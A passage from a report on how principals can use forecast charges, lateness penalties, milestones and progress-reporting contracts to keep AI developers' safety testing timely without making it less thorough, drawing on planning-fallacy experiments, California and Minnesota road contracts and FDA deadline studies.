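| Origami (medians) | Flat fee | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Origami (medians) | For speed | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Anagrams (averages) | None for speed or accuracy | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Anagrams (averages) | For speed | 4.1 | about 5.5 |
| Anagrams (averages) | For speed and accuracy | 5.8 | 5.5 |

In both experiments, paying people for speed shortened their predictions more than it shortened the work. Paying them for accuracy removed the optimism in the anagram task, but in the earlier study of everyday jobs, just telling students that someone would check their predictions made no difference.

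The origami result is weaker when measured by means instead of medians. People paid a flat fee predicted a mean of 10.1 minutes and took 9.8, so they weren't optimistic on average, and paying for speed did not reduce the mean time.

Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald also surveyed households about their tax returns. People who expected a refund had a reason to file early, but they finished an average of 12 days later than they had predicted, compared with 4 days for people who expected to owe tax. The two groups filed at about the same time, so the prospect of a refund seems to have changed people's forecasts more than their behaviour. But the study didn't assign refunds at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

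Procrastination could explain some of this evidence even if people had no wish for pleasant beliefs. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, a later version of the theory by Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, therefore mentions a 1976 study of drivers queuing for petrol during the oil crisis. The drivers expected to wait 19 minutes and waited 29. They couldn't have lengthened the queue by putting off work, so procrastination doesn't explain their mistake.

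Other findings fit less well. According to the later version, people without a deadline become less optimistic as a task approaches. But when Byram asked people how long they would take to build a computer stand, they predicted an average of 65.7 minutes six months in advance and 48.2 minutes just before they started. They took 76.1 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because six months earlier they knew only that they might have to build it.

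There is also little evidence that better forecasts lead to earlier work. In the anagram experiment, people paid for accuracy made longer predictions but worked no faster. The 2008 paper counted this as weak evidence against the model. The later version treats it as consistent with the model, because in that version beliefs affect when people work, not how much work the task takes. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can't test whether payments change behaviour by changing beliefs. They propose asking people to choose how long to work before a break, since someone who expects a short task should stop sooner.

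A principal's main reason to pay for accurate forecasts is therefore to get better dates. The principal shouldn't assume that the developer will also start work earlier.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

An overconfident developer tends to choose a final date that is too early. But its intermediate deadlines can be too lenient, because they require too little early work. A team that thinks a job takes eight weeks will plan four weeks' work for the first half. If the job takes twelve, the team should have planned six.

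This is the main reason self-set deadlines are too lenient in the later version of the model. An outsider who knows how much work the job involves would set a stricter one. In the 2008 version, a person who also keeps enjoying the memory of an easy start does 3 units of the 12-unit job in the first period if there is no deadline. They would set themselves a deadline requiring 4.5 units in that period, while an outsider who wanted to spread the work evenly would require 6.

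The later model also predicts that people are more optimistic under an imposed deadline than under one they set themselves, because the imposed deadline protects them from the consequences of a bad plan. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite no experiment that tests this prediction. If they are right, a principal that imposes intermediate deadlines should expect the developer's own forecasts to become less accurate even as its work improves.

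Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) tested deadlines in two studies, which Brunnermeier and colleagues describe. In the first, students on an executive course had to write three papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, and the other could choose its own. Most students who could choose set themselves early deadlines, on average 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the term, but these were later than the evenly spaced ones. The class with imposed deadlines got better grades. It also did better on a separate final project, averaging 86 against 77, so the deadlines don't seem to have helped the papers at the expense of other work. But the researchers assigned the conditions to whole classes, which may have differed in other ways.

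In the second study, people proofread three texts over three weeks. They were randomly assigned weekly deadlines, deadlines of their own choosing, or only a final deadline. The weekly group found the most errors, and the group with only a final deadline found the fewest. People who chose evenly spaced deadlines did about as well as those given weekly ones. This suggests that the spacing mattered more than who set the deadlines, though people who choose evenly spaced deadlines may also be more organised.

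These were short tasks for individuals, and the proofreading study was small. The tasks also had clear measures of quality, such as the number of errors found. Imposed deadlines might work less well for safety tests, where an outsider can't easily tell whether a team met the date by working earlier or by testing less.

AI developers write most of their dated safety goals themselves. An outsider who wanted to improve one could keep the final date and ask the developer to finish more of the work in the first half of the period.

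### Charging for a wrong forecast

A principal can also charge the developer for an inaccurate forecast, whether or not the tests finish late. The developer first states a probability *r* that it will finish the tests on time. Afterwards it pays *K* times the squared difference between *r* and the result, which is 1 if the tests finish on time and 0 if they finish late.

A developer that states 90% pays 0.01*K* if it finishes on time and 0.81*K* if it is late. If its true chance of finishing on time is 40%, it pays 0.49*K* on average. If it had stated 40%, it would have paid 0.24*K*. For any true probability *p*, the average charge is

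$$K\,[(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)]$$

The first term is zero only when the stated probability is the true one. The second reflects the uncertainty of the work and doesn't depend on the forecast. A developer therefore expects the smallest penalty if it states what it believes, which removes the reason to give a deliberately optimistic estimate.

A sincere mistake is harder to correct. A developer that is sure its chance is 90% will say so and expect to pay only 0.09*K*. It has no reason to check its records because it doesn't think it is wrong. Lateness penalties have a worse version of this problem.

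A developer with some doubt about its estimate has a reason to check it. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the right figure is 90% and a 20% chance that it is 40%. Finding out which is right would save it 0.04*K* on average, so if *K* is $10 million, it should be willing to spend up to $400,000 on a careful review of past projects.

Repeated charges could also make the developer doubt its 90% estimate. With *K* at $1 million, it would expect to pay about $450,000 over five rounds of tests but would actually pay about $2.45 million on average. A gap that large is hard to blame on bad luck.

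If the developer then accepts that extra capacity cuts its chance of lateness from 60% to 20%, the principal can get it to buy that capacity with a lateness penalty of $7.5 million instead of $60 million.

### Padded schedules

A charge for wrong forecasts can reward a developer for finishing late. A developer that states a 40% chance of finishing on time pays 0.36*K* if it is on time but only 0.16*K* if it is late. In the extreme case, it could state 0%, finish late on purpose and pay nothing. A lateness penalty of at least *K* prevents this, because delay then costs at least as much as it saves.

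Forecasts of how long a job will take have a similar weakness. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2020) warn that people paid for accurate estimates may inflate them and then stretch out the work to fit. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald's anagram study provides some evidence of this. Participants paid for accuracy but not for speed predicted longer times, took longer and still overestimated.

Lorko and colleagues have studied the problem in a series of experiments. In the first, 93 people estimated how long a simple, repetitive maths task would take and then did it, according to Macquarie University's *About time*. The researchers warn managers that too much emphasis on finishing on time can slow projects down, and recommend rewarding speed as well as accuracy.

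The reward for speed has to be large enough to keep the developer from working slowly to match its forecast. Suppose a round of tests is equally likely to take 5 weeks or 11, and the developer pays $100,000 times the square of its error in weeks. An honest forecast of 8 weeks is always wrong by three, so it costs $900,000. If the developer instead forecasts 11 weeks and works slowly when the tests go well, it pays nothing. A charge for each week the tests take makes this less attractive, but the charge has to reach $600,000 a week before the developer loses any reason to work slowly. This is because a team that forecast 8 weeks and could finish in 5 initially saves forecast charges at that rate by slowing down.

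A weekly charge that high gives the developer a strong reason to test less, and by the logic of the 2008 model it may also make the team more optimistic. The principal can set a lower weekly charge if it also reduces the charge for forecast errors. If the forecast charge is $20,000 times the squared error, a weekly charge of $120,000 is enough.

The principal can also compare the developer's estimate with how long similar tests have taken. Giving planners more detailed specifications does little by itself to remove their bias, and Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Project Schedules*, tested historical information as an alternative. But if the developer has stretched out its past tests to match padded estimates, its records will make the next padded estimate look normal. Records of the hours people spent testing would be harder to distort this way than start and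 finish dates.

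## Choosing between a fixed deadline, a daily charge and milestones

The form of a lateness penalty can matter as much as its size because it affects which plan a developer chooses. A developer who misses a fixed deadline owes the whole penalty, however short the delay, while a daily charge grows with each late day. The same developer might gamble on a risky shortcut under a fixed deadline but avoid it under a daily charge. Milestones make further time or money depend on intermediate results.

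### Two plans for a 12-week deadline

Suppose a developer has 12 weeks to finish a round of safety tests. Under plan A, it runs the tests with software it already has. This takes 13 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of one week, so about two-thirds of the time it takes between 12 and 14 weeks. Under plan B, the developer first rebuilds its software to automate most of the work. This takes 14 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of four weeks. Assume both times are normally distributed.

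Both plans will probably finish late. Plan A finishes on time only if it is at least one standard deviation faster than its average, which happens in 16% of cases. Plan B needs to be only half a standard deviation faster, which happens in 31%. A developer that wants to avoid a fixed penalty should therefore choose plan B, although it is slower on average and has a 31% chance of finishing more than four weeks late.

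The cost of a daily charge depends on the average delay, counting an on-time finish as zero. For a plan with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and a deadline *D*, this is

$$\text{expected delay} = \sigma\,[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - D}{\sigma}$$

where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and *Φ*(*z*) is the area to its left. The expected delay is 1.1 weeks for plan A and 2.8 weeks for plan B, so a daily charge favours plan A.

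A principal might cap the charge so that a long delay doesn't ruin the developer. The table shows what happens at a rate of $1 million a week.

| Penalty | Average cost of plan A | Average cost of plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M for any delay | $0.84M | $0.69M | B |
| $1M a week, up to $1M | $0.68M | $0.65M | B |
| $1M a week, up to $2M | $1.00M | $1.20M | A |
| $1M a week, no cap | $1.08M | $2.79M | A |

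If the cap is worth less than about nine days of charges, plan B is cheaper, because the cap limits the charge for its very long delays. A fixed deadline is the extreme case, where the charge reaches its cap immediately. Once a developer has reached the cap, finishing sooner saves it no money.

If the developer is ahead of schedule and each plan would take two weeks less, plan A is on time in 84% of cases and plan B in 50%, so plan A becomes the better choice even under a fixed deadline. In the original example, postponing the deadline by five days would be enough to make plan A the better choice.

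A developer that misjudges its odds of being late may therefore start with the cautious plan, thinking it is ahead, and switch to the gamble once it discovers that it is behind. By then it has less time to check whether its new software works. (A developer that has fallen behind its rivals may have a similar reason to gamble.)

A daily charge that starts at the deadline can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose plan C takes 12.5 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of four weeks. It is faster than plan A, but its expected delay past the deadline is 1.9 weeks, so the developer would still choose A. If the charge ran from the first day of work, the developer would save money whenever it finished early, and it would choose C. Road departments call this kind of charge lane rental because the contractor pays for each day it closes a lane.

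### Bidding on price and time in California

Some of the best evidence on how such charges work comes from road building. In a standard Californian contract, the state's transport department sets the number of days and awards the job to the lowest bidder. For some large jobs on busy roads, it asks each contractor to bid a price (A) and a number of days (B). The department multiplies the days by a daily "user cost", which is meant to reflect the delay to drivers, then adds the price and awards the job to the contractor with the lowest total.

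Suppose the user cost is $15,000 a day, about the average. A bid of $20 million and 300 days scores $24.5 million, and a bid of $21 million and 200 days scores $24 million. The faster contractor wins and receives its $21 million, but it owes a daily charge if it takes longer than 200 days. For each day a contractor adds to its bid, it has to lower its price by $15,000 to keep the same score.

Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, studied more than 1,300 contracts awarded between 2003 and 2008. Under A+B bidding, winning contractors promised to finish in about 60% of the time the department's engineers had allowed, and they nearly always met those deadlines. The time saved was worth about $6.4 million per contract to drivers, while winning bids were about $1.5 million higher than on similar standard contracts. The gain would be smaller on an ordinary contract,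 because the department chose A+B bidding for jobs where delays were especially costly.

The working paper also simulated A+B bidding for every contract, with a user cost equal to the estimated harm to drivers. The benefit to drivers, minus the contractors' extra costs, was $1.52 billion, or 29% of the contracts' value. The published version, *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), lowered this estimate to $1.14 billion, or nearly 22%. It also found that A+B contracts finished 30–40% faster than similar standard ones.

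A much smaller charge could achieve most of the gain. In the working paper's simulation, a charge of one-tenth of the harm to drivers produced a net benefit of about $1.2 billion, because a contractor can save the first few days cheaply by cutting out slack before it has to pay for night shifts and larger crews. On the paper's estimates, saving half as many days costs only about one-sixteenth as much. Shortening every official deadline by 10% saved drivers about a fifth as much as the full charge did.

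In some of its first A+B contracts, the department set the charge for a late day below the user cost. Contractors promised to do the whole job in one day, because each day they cut from the bid improved their score by more than the charge for a late day. The department now sets the charge equal to the user cost. AI developers could be similarly tempted to promise an early date if they gain more credit for announcing it than they lose by missing it.

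To check whether faster contractors did worse work, Bajari and Lewis compared the department's deductions for breaches such as late completion or failure to meet specifications. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of contract. This is reassuring, but deductions are a crude measure of quality because they mix lateness with bad workmanship and exclude defects that inspectors don't notice or that appear years later.

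Another weakness of A+B bidding is that contractors choose their dates before they know what will go wrong. If the ground turns out to be easy to dig, a contractor with little reward for finishing early may use up the days it bid. Gao, Zhang and Zhao, in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, estimate from Californian contracts that an efficient lane-rental charge would cut the total cost to society by about 43% on average.

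### Daily work records from Minnesota

A second study, *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), shows how contractors adjust once work has begun. It uses engineers' daily records of weather, delays and hours worked on 466 Minnesota road and bridge contracts. The average contract was worth $1.2 million and allowed 37 working days. Late contractors owed a daily charge of $1,250 or $1,500 on a contract of that size, depending on the year.

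Contractors finished about 55% of the contracts early, 34% late, and 11% exactly on time. They tended to work longer days when a job needed more hours than expected. This is what one would expect if contractors with moderately bad luck speed up just enough to avoid the charge, while those with very bad luck accept being late.

The model behind the study shows how fast a late contractor will work. Working more hours a day raises wages because of overtime, but it also means fewer days of paying for equipment and lateness. The cheapest pace, in hours a day, is

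$$s = \sqrt{\frac{rK + c}{bL}}$$

Here *rK* is the daily cost of equipment, *c* is the daily charge, *L* is the number of workers, and *b* is the increase in the hourly wage for each extra hour in the working day. Because of the square root, quadrupling the charge less than doubles the pace.

The engineers collected the charge in only 24% of late cases, since they could waive it once drivers could use the road safely. The usual chance of being charged for finishing late was probably higher, because contractors who expected to be charged had more reason to finish on time. Lewis and Bajari estimated it at 45%. They also estimated that doubling the charge would lower the chance of lateness by around 20%, but the state did not set charges at random, so other differences between the contracts may explain part of the estimated effect.

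They then simulated several policies, using the contracts for which they could estimate traffic delays and weighting the results to match the full sample.

| Policy | Working days taken | Net gain per contract, compared with no charge |
|---|---|---|
| Existing charges, often waived | 37.8 | $27,000 |
| Existing charges, always collected | 35.8 | $59,000 |
| Always collected, with deadlines 10% earlier | 35.1 | $71,000 |
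| Late days charged at 10% of traffic delay cost | 36.3 | $89,000 |
| Every day charged at 10% of traffic delay cost | 30.6 | $293,000 |

A daily charge from the first day gains about $267,000 more per contract than the existing policy. Most contractors would have finished early anyway, and a charge that starts at the deadline gives them no reason to go faster. The daily charge exposes contractors to more risk, but the standard deviation of their payments was only about $12,000. The published version, *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts, and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2014), similarly reports that a better contract would raise welfare by 22.5% of the contract's value and the standard deviation of contractors' costs by less than 1% of that value.

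The result for the daily charge is less certain than the others. The state never offered a reward for early completion, so Lewis and Bajari had to infer the cost of finishing early from contracts that finished on time or late. But contractors who faced a permanent daily charge might find cheaper ways to speed up, such as hiring larger crews from the start.

The Minnesota study assumed that faster work was of the same quality, because an engineer inspects each site and can impose further penalties for poor work. It did not test this assumption.

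### What an AI release lacks

A late road harms the public every day, and the department can estimate the harm from the number of drivers and the time each one loses. A late safety test may harm nobody outside the company if the release waits for the results, and the delay might even make the public safer. A daily charge makes more sense when lateness exposes people to risk, for instance when staff or customers are already using a model that lacks a promised safeguard. Even then, the harm per day is much harder to estimate than time lost in traffic.

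Road contracts also describe the finished product in detail. Inspectors check the materials, and each contractor posts a bond that the client can claim if the contractor fails to complete the job. Safety tests have no equally complete specification, and a team can finish them all without using basic techniques, as happened in some of Anthropic's early evaluations.

Minnesota's engineers also decided which delays were the contractor's fault. They recorded an average of 84 hours of unavoidable delay per contract, compared with 356 hours of work. Someone would have to make similar judgements about an AI developer's delays. A data centre failure might count as unavoidable, but a delay caused by retraining the model in the final week would be the developer's fault.

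A+B bidding depends on competition as well. Several contractors can bid to resurface the same road, and their bids show how quickly someone could do it. Developers don't compete to test one another's models, but a government or developer that hired an outside testing firm could ask for bids on price and time. It would need to specify the tests first. Otherwise, the firm that planned the fewest tests could win by offering the earliest date.

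### Milestones that everyone can see

A milestone can make a risky plan safer by showing early that the plan is failing. In a simpler version of plan B, the rebuilt software has an even chance of working. The tests take 10 weeks if it works and 18 if it doesn't. The average is still 14 weeks, and the expected delay is three weeks.

Suppose the team reviews the new software after three weeks and switches to plan A if it is failing. The bad outcome then takes about 16 weeks instead of 18, which cuts the expected delay to two weeks. If the team could tell after one week that the software was failing, the expected delay would be about one week, slightly less than for plan A alone.

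A milestone is useful only if it tests the doubtful part of the plan. Knowing that the team has written half the code won't help much if the doubt is whether the automated tests give correct results. Someone also has to act on a bad review, which is harder for a team that still believes it can catch up.

### Progress that only the developer can see

The principal often can't check a milestone and has to rely on the developer's report. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) ask whether the principal can still use such reports. They cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most commonly about estimates and project status.

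In the model, a project needs two breakthroughs. The principal pays the running costs and can see when the project is complete, but only the agent knows when the first breakthrough happens. The agent can secretly spend the money on something else, which slows the work.

A single deadline works badly here. If it is close and the agent still hasn't made the first breakthrough, the agent has little chance of making both in time, so it stops trying and keeps spending the money. The principal would like to cancel the project at that point. But if the principal threatened to cancel unless the agent reported progress, the agent would report progress whether or not it had made any.

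Green and Taylor show that the best contract uses a soft deadline. The principal guarantees funding until that date, then asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent reports one, it gets a short hard deadline for finishing the project. Otherwise it goes on probation, during which the principal may cancel the project at random at any moment. If the agent reports a breakthrough during probation, it gets the same short deadline.

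An invented example shows why the agent tells the truth. Suppose each breakthrough takes ten weeks on average and is equally likely to come at any moment, however long the agent has been waiting. The hard deadline is ten weeks, and a project on probation also survives for ten weeks on average. For simplicity, assume the agent cares only about its chance of finishing.

| The agent's position | Chance of finishing if it tells the truth | Chance if it lies |
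|---|---|---|
| Has made the first breakthrough | 63% | 50% (hides it and stays on probation) |
| Has not made it | 32% | 26% (claims it and takes the hard deadline) |

An agent that falsely claims progress has to make two breakthroughs in ten weeks instead of one. The short deadline makes the lie unattractive. If it were 30 weeks, an agent without a breakthrough would have an 80% chance of finishing if it lied and only 47% if it told the truth. The random cancellation matters too. If the principal cancelled every project without reported progress, an honest agent without a breakthrough would have no chance of finishing. If it never cancelled any, an agent with a breakthrough could hide it to avoid the hard deadline.

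Overconfidence can remove the agent's incentive to tell the truth. Suppose each breakthrough takes ten weeks on average, but an agent that hasn't yet made one believes it takes five. The agent then puts its chance of finishing at 59% if it lies and 58% if it tells the truth, so it lies, even though telling the truth would actually give it the better chance. A principal dealing with an overconfident developer should set a shorter hard deadline or a more lenient probation than it would for a developer who plans accurately.

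In the model, the principal does better if the milestone is set so that the first stage is moderately harder than the second, though not if it is much harder. The principal also gains from making progress reports slightly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork. Keeping the agent ignorant of its own progress makes the principal worse off.

Funders rarely announce that they will cancel projects at random, but some have vague rules that may work similarly. Green and Taylor mention the US National Institutes of Health, which warns researchers that they risk losing some funding if a progress report is "extremely late". A principal could also choose a random cancellation date in advance and keep it secret.

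An AI developer's board might use such a contract for a team that is building a new safeguard. The first stage would be to find a method that works at all, and the second to make it reliable. If the board ended the project, it should drop that team's approach but keep the requirement to have a safeguard. The model also assumes that the principal, here the board, can tell when the project is finished. The board could judge this better by paying outsiders to attack the safeguard than by taking the team's word that it was ready.

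### Setbacks, restarts and risk

Progress can also disappear, as when a developer retrains a model and the testers have to start again. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies a project that is complete only after a set period without a setback. Because the sponsor can't see setbacks, a contractor that has wasted a month could invent one as an excuse, or delay reporting a real one.

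The best contract in their model starts with a time budget. The contractor receives a fixed fee on completion, plus a bonus proportional to the time left in the budget. The bonus works like a daily charge, since every day the contractor takes reduces its pay by the same amount. Early setbacks use up some of the budget but have no other consequence. If a setback leaves too little time to finish, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling the project and extending the budget just enough to finish without another setback.

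Suppose a full round of tests takes six weeks and a setback occurs with three weeks left. With a fixed deadline, the contractor could not succeed, so it would stop working and collect its funding until the time ran out. Guaranteed extensions would let it report setbacks indefinitely. A 50% chance of cancellation and a 50% chance of an extension to six weeks would keep the average time left at three weeks and give the contractor a reason to keep working.

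Projects under this contract can run far beyond their original schedule, and the sponsor may still cancel them. A long overrun therefore doesn't prove bad management or careless forecasting. The usual time budget is also longer than the project's expected duration, which leaves some room for setbacks. If the sponsor can't commit to cancelling at random, it should allow even more time at the start.

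Feng and colleagues, like Green and Taylor, assume that the sponsor can tell whether the finished product works. A contractor can't hide a setback forever if the software has to run on delivery. But a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in the last week of testing could keep quiet and release a model that seems to work well. A time budget would not prevent this unless someone else also examined the model.

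*Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a project in which everyone can see the progress but only the agent can see its own effort. Progress moves up and down at random, and the agent's effort pushes it towards a target. The principal should ask for more effort as the target gets closer, and abandon the project if progress falls too far. Because hidden effort is expensive to motivate, the principal gives up sooner and chooses a less ambitious target than it would if it could observe the effort.

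In one version, the principal can pay to start again with a new approach. The paper's examples include early-stage AI models that developers retrain from scratch after poor results. Compared with a principal that can see effort, one that cannot may restart too readily when a new attempt would begin close to the target. It may also keep the old approach too long when a new attempt would begin far from the target, because starting again would require a lot of further effort.

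Another version lets the agent work in a riskier way that speeds up progress but makes the project more likely to collapse. The best contract allows this risk while the project is far from completion. Once the project is close, the contract deters risk by penalising a collapse and reducing the reward for progress. A fixed deadline can instead encourage risk near the end, because a team that is behind then has the most to gain from it.

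A developer could follow the same pattern by letting its testers try unproven software in the first few weeks and requiring established methods for the final round. This reasoning applies to risks that fall on the project itself, such as wasting a month on tools that don't work. The principal has much less reason to allow a risk at any stage if a collapse could harm people outside the company, as when staff give an untested model internet access.

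## Preventing a deadline from shortening safety work

A developer can avoid a lateness penalty by testing less, and outsiders rarely see how carefully a team has tested a model. A principal therefore needs to know how strong a penalty can safely be, and what else can keep the developer from cutting tests short.

### Why rewards for speed can reduce thoroughness

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity, which the test doesn't measure.

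In a simple version of the model, a testing team puts effort *s* into speed and *q* into thoroughness. The principal pays *a* for each unit of speed but can't pay for thoroughness, because it can't see it. The team also cares about both tasks for its own reasons, such as professional pride, with strength *n* for speed and *m* for thoroughness. Its effort costs

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(s^2 + q^2) + k\,s\,q$$

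where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much harder work on one task makes work on the other. The team then chooses

$$q = \frac{m - k\,(n + a)}{1 - k^2}$$

so a higher reward for speed lowers thoroughness whenever *k* is above zero. If a unit of speed is worth *b* to the principal and a unit of thoroughness is worth *h*, the reward that is best for the two sides together is

$$a^* = b - k\,h$$

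The table gives an example in which speed is worth 4, thoroughness is worth 6, *k* is 0.5, and the team's own concern for each task is 4.

| Reward for speed | Speed | Thoroughness | Benefit to both sides, less the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 37.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 32 |

A principal that paid the full value of speed would get no thoroughness. The best reward is 1, but it would be zero if thoroughness were worth 8. In general, the principal should pay nothing for speed if *kh* is at least *b*, which is likely when thoroughness is very valuable and the two tasks compete for the same hours. The reward should be even smaller if the team dislikes risk and luck strongly affects the finishing date.

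Holmström and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case. Suppose the team cares only about its total hours, would work a reasonable number of them without a bonus, and produces nothing of value unless it is somewhat thorough. Even a tiny reward for speed would then shift all its effort from thoroughness to speed, so the principal should offer fixed pay.

This result depends on the team's willingness to test thoroughly for fixed pay, without a reward for it. Speed and thoroughness also don't always compete. Better test software can improve both, in which case a reward for speed may also lead to more thorough testing.

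*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar imbalance in public agencies. Everyone can see when a regulator misses a deadline, but the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

### What two lost weeks can cost

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 1,000 trials, and testers can run 1,000 trials a week. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

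| Weeks of testing | Trials | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2% |

Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, and testers run 1,000 independent tests a week. Cutting testing from three weeks to one makes them about seven times as likely to miss the failure. If people then use the model a million times a day in similar ways, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

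Independence means that the result of one trial doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. Real tests often don't meet this condition. If the 3,000 trials were rewordings of only 300 questions, and all rewordings of a question gave the same result, the testers would in effect have run 300 trials and would miss the failure 74% of the time. Extra weeks help much more if testers use them to try new things. The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the failure when they see it.

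A developer's temptation to cut testing depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose one model in five has such a flaw, and releasing a flawed model does $50 million of harm. Cutting the two weeks of testing then raises the average harm by about $3.2 million. A developer that had to pay for all of it would skip the two weeks only if being late cost more than $1.6 million a week. If it expected to pay for only a tenth, it would skip them once being late cost just over $160,000 a week.

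A larger penalty can also increase errors disproportionately. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, Carpenter described a mathematical model he built with Justin Grimmer, in which doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could at least quadruple the size of the error. The risk also grows disproportionately in the example above, where cutting one week from a three-week test adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of missing the failure and cutting two weeks adds about 32.

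### Deadlines in US drug review

Some of the best evidence on whether deadlines weaken safety reviews comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines of 12 months for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs, such as those that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997.

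The FDA was supposed to meet the deadline for nine in ten drugs and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short. A drug that was already late no longer counted towards the target, so the FDA had much less reason to hurry it.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. After 1992, this likelihood for priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth after Congress changed the deadline. This is strong evidence that the deadlines caused approvals to bunch in those months.

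Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked the bunching to safety problems in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. According to Harvard Magazine, companies or regulators were three times as likely to withdraw drugs approved just before a deadline. These drugs were also two to seven times as likely to receive a black-box warning, the most severe warning on a US drug label.

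The FDA disputed the data. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency couldn't reproduce the results, and one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said in a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

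Carpenter published a reanalysis that July. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results.

| Analysis | Severe safety problems, drugs approved near the deadline | Severe safety problems, other drugs |
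|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of those 13 belonged in the second group, the difference would shrink to 10% versus 7%. Such misclassification is a serious concern because the two sides disagreed about when the FDA had approved some drugs. Carpenter's team counted only 28% of the drugs as approved near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority".

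The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease treated, novelty, priority status, year and company experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so tripling them raises a 5% chance to about 14%.) These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved near the deadline also led to more safety alerts.

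Clark Nardinelli, who had written the FDA's reply in 2008, and his fellow economists Schick and Lanthier then challenged the new study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they used corrected data and allowed for those explanations, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

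### Rushed reviews or harder drugs?

Even if the link is real, rushing may not explain it. A drug with worrying side effects may take longer to review, so the FDA would tend to approve it near the deadline, and it might cause problems later no matter how carefully the FDA reviewed it.

Carpenter's team gave several reasons to doubt this explanation. In the 2008 data, drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind. The 2012 study also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that had taken the FDA about as long to approve before 1992, when there were no deadlines, and the results still pointed to a deadline effect. This comparison is useful because drugs that were hard to review would have taken a long time in both periods.

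The evidence about outside advice is more ambiguous. The FDA sometimes consults a committee of experts about a drug before deciding whether to approve it. In 2008, Carpenter's team treated a committee meeting as a sign of a difficult drug, and found that drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely to have had one. In 2012, they treated a missing meeting as a possible sign of haste. They found that the FDA held fewer meetings after deadlines began, but they found significantly fewer for drugs approved near the deadline in only one of two analyses. A lack of meetings could mean that these drugs were easy to judge, or that the FDA skipped a useful step.

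FDA staff told government inspectors in a 2003 survey that they had too little time for debate. The inspectors reported a rush to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. Labels contain the warnings that doctors rely on, so the rush could explain why the FDA later had to strengthen some of those warnings.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, help to separate the effects of haste from those of difficulty by examining approval dates. Regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, even where no formal deadline falls then. Those drugs cause more hospitalisations and deaths, and the effect is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. A difficult drug might need most of its allotted ten months of review, but there is no obvious reason why difficulty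 would make approvals cluster around these dates. The timing of companies' applications may explain some of this pattern.

Deadlines almost certainly cause regulators to bunch their decisions. Haste probably also causes some safety problems, although nobody has shown convincingly how many. The 1992 deadlines may still have been justified, because patients also suffer while they wait for a good drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits may have outweighed the harm.

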